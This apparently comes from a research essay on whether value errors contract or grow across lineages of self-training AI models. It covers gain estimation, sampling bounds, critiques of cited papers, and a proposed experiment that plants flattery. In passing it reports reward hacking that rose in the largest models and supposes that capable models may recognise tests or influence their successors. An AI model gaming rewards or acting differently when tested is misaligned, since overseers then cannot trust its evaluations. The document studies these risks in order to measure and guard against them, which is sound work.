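Dividing gaps also removes some systematic errors. The ratio of the gaps stays the same if the tests miss a fixed amount or a fixed proportion of every error. The method fails if the tests become less sensitive over time, for instance because later models recognize them more often. If the fraction of the error that the tests detect falls by 10% each generation, a true gain of 1.1 is measured as 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Adding more lineages would not help, because they would all have the same bias.

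### One growing error among a thousand

A gain estimated from total error can be precise and still fail to predict what happens later. Suppose that a model's values can be wrong in 1,000 independent directions, and that the initial error is the same size in each. The loop multiplies the error by 0.9 in 999 of the directions and by 1.2 in the remaining one. Measured by length, the total error after n generations, as a share of its starting size, is

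√((999 × 0.9^(2n) + 1.2^(2n))/1,000)

| Generation | Total error | Apparent gain in that generation | Growing direction's share of squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 24% |
| 11 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.53 | 1.14 | 85% |
| 19 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 98% |

For the first five generations, the loop looks almost the same as one with a gain of 0.9 in every direction. A developer extrapolating from those generations would expect the error to shrink to 14% of its starting size by generation 19. Instead, it falls to 39% by generation 11, then grows and passes its starting size by generation 19. A developer who tracked the average size of the 1,000 errors instead of their combined length would see the growth even later, because the average falls to 15% by generation 22 and does not pass its starting value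 until generation 38.

Planting an error reveals this growth only if the error includes the growing direction. Researchers who planted errors in 100 of the 1,000 directions, chosen at random, would have a 10% chance of including it. They could instead score all 1,000 separately, but this could produce false alarms. With a standard error of 0.14 for each gain, about 16 of the 999 shrinking directions would appear to have a gain of 1.2 or more. With a standard error of 0.05, probably none would, so precise measurement matters even more when researchers search for the worst direction.

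The example shows why an average over many kinds of misconduct can hide a small flaw that will later dominate. It is simplified, since real models have no predefined list of 1,000 directions and their errors influence one another. Researchers should report the fastest-growing scores along with the average, and retest those scores in new lineages to exclude any that grew by chance.

### Why samples give only a lower bound

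Contraction and small-gain conditions require an upper bound on the gain over every error and every state the loop might reach. The largest gain found in a sample of errors is only a lower bound on the true maximum, because the gain could be much larger for errors or states that researchers did not test.

A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the difference between two inputs. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, argues that no upper bound on this constant is possible without sampling every point, but a lower confidence bound is. Keslin computes the lower bound from noisy observations by finding the smallest Lipschitz constant among plausible functions. Under certain conditions, this bound approaches the true constant as the samples fill the space.

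Suppose the gain is 0.5 for 99% of the states a model could be in and 3 for the remaining 1%. Fifty tests at random states would miss this dangerous region about 60% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require about 300 tests. The number of tests needed can grow quickly as more traits matter. If the dangerous region covers half the range of each of ten independent traits, it occupies about one thousandth of all states, and finding it with 95% probability takes about 3,100 tests, or about 3.1 million with 20 traits.

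*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that the estimation gets harder with more dimensions whatever the function. For a worst case, *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) limits the chance that n random samples fail to come within a margin δ of the true constant to at most

3 exp(−nκδ^(2q−1))

where q is the number of dimensions and κ is a constant that depends on q. If δ is 0.1, then, leaving changes in κ aside, each additional dimension multiplies the required number of samples by 100.

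A lower bound above 1 is still useful because it shows that the loop does not contract on the chosen measure, but a lower bound of 0.7 does not show that it contracts. To get an upper bound, researchers need an assumption about the untested states. For example, if the gain changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, and every state is within 2 units of a tested one, then a measured maximum of 0.7 means the true maximum is at most 0.9. Nobody has established a limit on how fast the gain can change for language models, and their sudden changes in behavior make such a limit doubtful.

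### From weaker models to stronger ones

Self-improvement takes a lineage into states that no existing model has reached, so developers would have to extrapolate. Suppose researchers estimate gains of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 at three model sizes, each ten times the one before, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. A straight line through these points reaches a gain of 1.0 two sizes later. But the forecast has a standard error of about 0.11, so the gain at that size could plausibly be anywhere from 0.78, where errors would shrink rapidly, to 1.22, where they would grow rapidly.

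This calculation assumes a linear trend. Under consistency training, reward hacking fell in most runs but rose in the largest models, so an estimate from the smaller models would have had the wrong sign for the largest ones. More capable models may also recognize tests or influence their successors in ways that weaker models cannot. The forecast's standard error does not account for either possibility.

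### A contraction condition without an estimate

*SAHOO*, from March 2026, comes closest to applying a contraction condition to self-improving AI. A model with 8 billion parameters revised its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and factual accuracy, for up to 20 cycles per task. An appendix to *SAHOO* assumes that the expected drift D follows

D_(c+1) = L D_c + Lμ

where c is the cycle and μ is the average gain in quality per cycle. This is the simple recurrence with a gain of L and a disturbance of Lμ. If L is below 1, the drift levels off at Lμ/(1 − L), and the appendix calls this the contractive regime. But the paper never estimates L, so it does not establish that the system was in this regime.

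The appendix also uses the same symbol for a different quantity, the maximum change in drift per unit change in quality. A value below 1 there does not imply contraction. If each unit of quality adds 0.5 units of drift and none of the drift fades, the loop gain is 1, and drift keeps growing as long as quality does. The average drift score was 0.335 and the average gain in quality was 0.088, so if quality rose steadily, drift per unit of quality must have been at least 3.8, which is above 1.

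The data might have allowed a rough estimate of the gain. Average drift rose in the early cycles and leveled off by the third to fifth. If it had covered 95% of the distance to its final level by the fourth cycle, the gain would be about 0.47, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. However, this gain would only describe how far revised answers move from the first draft. The drift score combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and distribution, so correcting a mistake can also count as drift. The system improved each answer through new prompts and did not train a successor, so no error could pass into a later model's weights.

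The reported convergence figures are inconsistent. One passage gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5%, but also gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5% and matches another passage. A summary table gives 91.0%, while a figure caption gives 72.5% as the share that did not converge. None of these figures would show that values were stable, because a task counted as converged when its quality score changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, and drift could still be increasing then. Drift trended slightly upward on average. It was flat or falling in 121 tasks, but the increases in the other 68 outweighed the decreases.

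### Contraction rates for generated samples

Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) measure contraction rates in *Anchored or Drifting* for a different purpose, which is to find out whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. They repeatedly feed a model's output back to it as input and track the distance from the original sample. The distance rises and then flattens. They summarize its path by the level at which it flattens and by a contraction rate λ (lambda), where smaller values mean faster contraction.

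Their theory applies near a memorized sample, which acts as a fixed point. There, the rate is

λ = 1 − s²m

where s measures how much of the sample the model regenerates at each step, and m measures how sharply the model's probability peaks at the sample. The distance from the sample eventually stays below about ε/(1 − λ), where ε is the error added at each step. This has the same form as the error floor. The features that they extract from each path serve as estimates of the rate, the floor or some combination of them.

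In a controlled test with small image models, samples from outside the training data ended 1.5 to 2 times as far from their starting points as training samples did. For one model, a classifier that used a single pass identified 43% of the training samples while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. With 15 passes, it identified 99%. Using the same computing power on separate variations of the original sample did not produce the same improvement. Repeated passes can reveal properties that a single pass does not, which supports following a lineage for several generations. But the model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and the contraction was in the distance between samples, not between the values of successive models.

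### Testing for runaway capability

Jafari and colleagues propose statistical tests for capability growth. Let I be an AI model's capability. If I grows at a rate of at least aI^p, with a positive and p above 1, its predicted value becomes infinite in finite time. When I starts at 1, this happens no later than time 1/(a(p − 1)), which is 20 years if a = 0.1 per year and p = 1.5. If the growth rate is at most aI, capability can grow exponentially but stays finite at every date.

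To estimate p, they plot the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of capability and take the slope over a moving window of time. They conclude that feedback is strong enough for runaway growth only if the slope exceeds 1 by a sufficient margin of error. To detect a slope of 1 + δ, the number of effective observations must be about

(z_1 + z_2)² σ²/(δ²τ²)

where σ and τ are the standard deviations of the two logarithms, and z_1 and z_2 depend on the accepted rates of false alarms and missed detections. For a 5% rate of false alarms and a 20% rate of missed detections, (z_1 + z_2)² is about 6.2. If σ = 0.3, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the test needs about 56 observations, far more than the number of major models that one company releases in a few years.

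The slope also depends on where the capability scale has its zero. Suppose capability doubles every year, so that p is 1. Adding 10 to every score leaves the yearly increases unchanged, but at an original score of 10 the slope becomes 2, which would look like runaway growth. This example contradicts Jafari and colleagues' claim that the slope does not depend on such choices. Their standard scale sets capability to zero at a reference date, so the result depends on that date. Adding a constant to every error does not change the loop gain calculated from gaps, because the gaps stay the same.

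They illustrate the framework with stylized cases and do not apply the test to real data. The test concerns capability, but the formula for the number of observations is also useful for value error. Suppose researchers want to show that a gain of 0.9 is below 1 (δ = 0.1), and each successor's measured error has a random component with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the starting errors vary naturally with a standard deviation of 0.05, the test needs about 99 lineages for one generation. If researchers plant an error of 0.2 in half of the lineages, the standard deviation of the starting errors rises to 0.1 and about 25 lineages are enough.

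### Learning a stability certificate from examples

Besides estimating the gain, researchers can test for stability by searching for a Lyapunov function or a contraction metric that fits observed lineages. Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) do this in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* for physical systems whose equations are unknown. They record n trajectories from random starting points and search a family of functions for one that decreases, with some margin, along every trajectory. They prove that the probability of the function failing on a new trajectory shrinks roughly in proportion to k/n, where k is the effective number of adjustable parameters in the family.

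One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that recovered its balance after a push. With 99% confidence, the Lyapunov function learned from 50,000 trajectories failed on at most 1.11% of new ones. When the researchers set aside a tenth of the trajectories for testing, the bound was 1.99%. In another experiment, they learned a contraction metric for a six-dimensional system from 4,000 trajectories, and the corresponding bound was 5.85%.

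To show that the function falls everywhere except within a distance ζ (zeta) of the fixed point, Boffi and colleagues need a number of trajectories proportional to k/ζ^(2p), where p is the number of dimensions. With ζ = 0.1, each additional dimension multiplies the requirement by 100. They note that this exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions about the system. This is discouraging for AI development, where each trajectory would be an entire lineage of trained models. The guarantee is also probabilistic and applies only to lineages that start from the same distribution. Finally, the theory assumes that researchers can observe the full state without noise, which is currently impossible for a model's values.

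Tsukamoto and colleagues survey neural contraction metrics, which use a neural network to represent a metric that varies from state to state. The standard method trains the network on metrics calculated from a model of the system's dynamics, which AI developers don't have. Learning the metric from trajectories alone brings back the sample requirement. If k is 10,000, a failure rate of 1% would require roughly a million trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

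Checking a function chosen in advance takes far fewer lineages than learning one. For example, researchers might predict that flattery plus eight times scoring bias will fall in every generation. If this sum does fall in every generation of 30 new lineages, they can be 95% confident that the prediction would fail in fewer than about 10% of similar lineages. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 lineages. A simple function based on an understanding of the training process is therefore more practical than a flexible one with thousands of parameters.

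### A feasible experiment

A useful first experiment could use a small open model and a single recipe, in which each model writes and filters training data for its successor. Researchers would plant one trait, such as flattery, at doses of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and run 12 lineages at each dose for five generations, for a total of 180 training runs. If each run took half an hour on one processor, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues on automated alignment research, training would take about 90 processor-hours, plus time for generating data and testing.

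All the models would face the same kinds of test, with new situations in each generation and a fixed evaluator. Researchers would use new random seeds for every lineage and generation and also measure several traits they had not planted. If the final errors vary between lineages with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap between two groups has a standard error of about 0.02. After five generations, an initial gap of 0.2 would shrink to about 0.12 with a gain of 0.9, stay at 0.20 with a gain of 1, and grow to about 0.32 with a gain of 1.1, so the experiment could distinguish these cases.

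| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Gaps shrink at a similar rate for both doses | The recipe reduces this inherited error over the range tested |
| Gaps stay the same | Inherited errors persist, so new ones will add up |
| Gaps grow | The largest gain exceeds 1, so the recipe does not contract on this measure |
| The small dose fades but the large one grows | A threshold may separate two basins of attraction |
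| Gaps shrink but the control group gets worse | New errors are the main problem, perhaps because of a biased evaluator or data filter |
| The planted trait fades, but another flaw grows with the dose | One error feeds another, and longer runs are necessary |

Researchers could test the theory of anchor data by repeating the experiment on a second set of lineages, with 20% of the training examples written by people and free of the planted trait. If each source of data influences the model in proportion to its share, the gain should fall by a fifth. For a loop with a gain of 1, the gap after five generations would then be 0.07 instead of 0.20. A much larger gap would mean that model-written data has more influence than its share, and that developers need more anchor data than the formula suggests.

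Even the most favorable result would apply only to one trait, one recipe and one size of model. The next step would be to use the small model to forecast the gap for a model ten times as large, publish that forecast, and then repeat the experiment at the larger size. An accurate forecast would be modest evidence that estimates carry over to stronger models, and a second accurate forecast at the next size would make the evidence more convincing. If the forecast failed, developers would have to measure the gain again at each new scale before letting a model train its successor.
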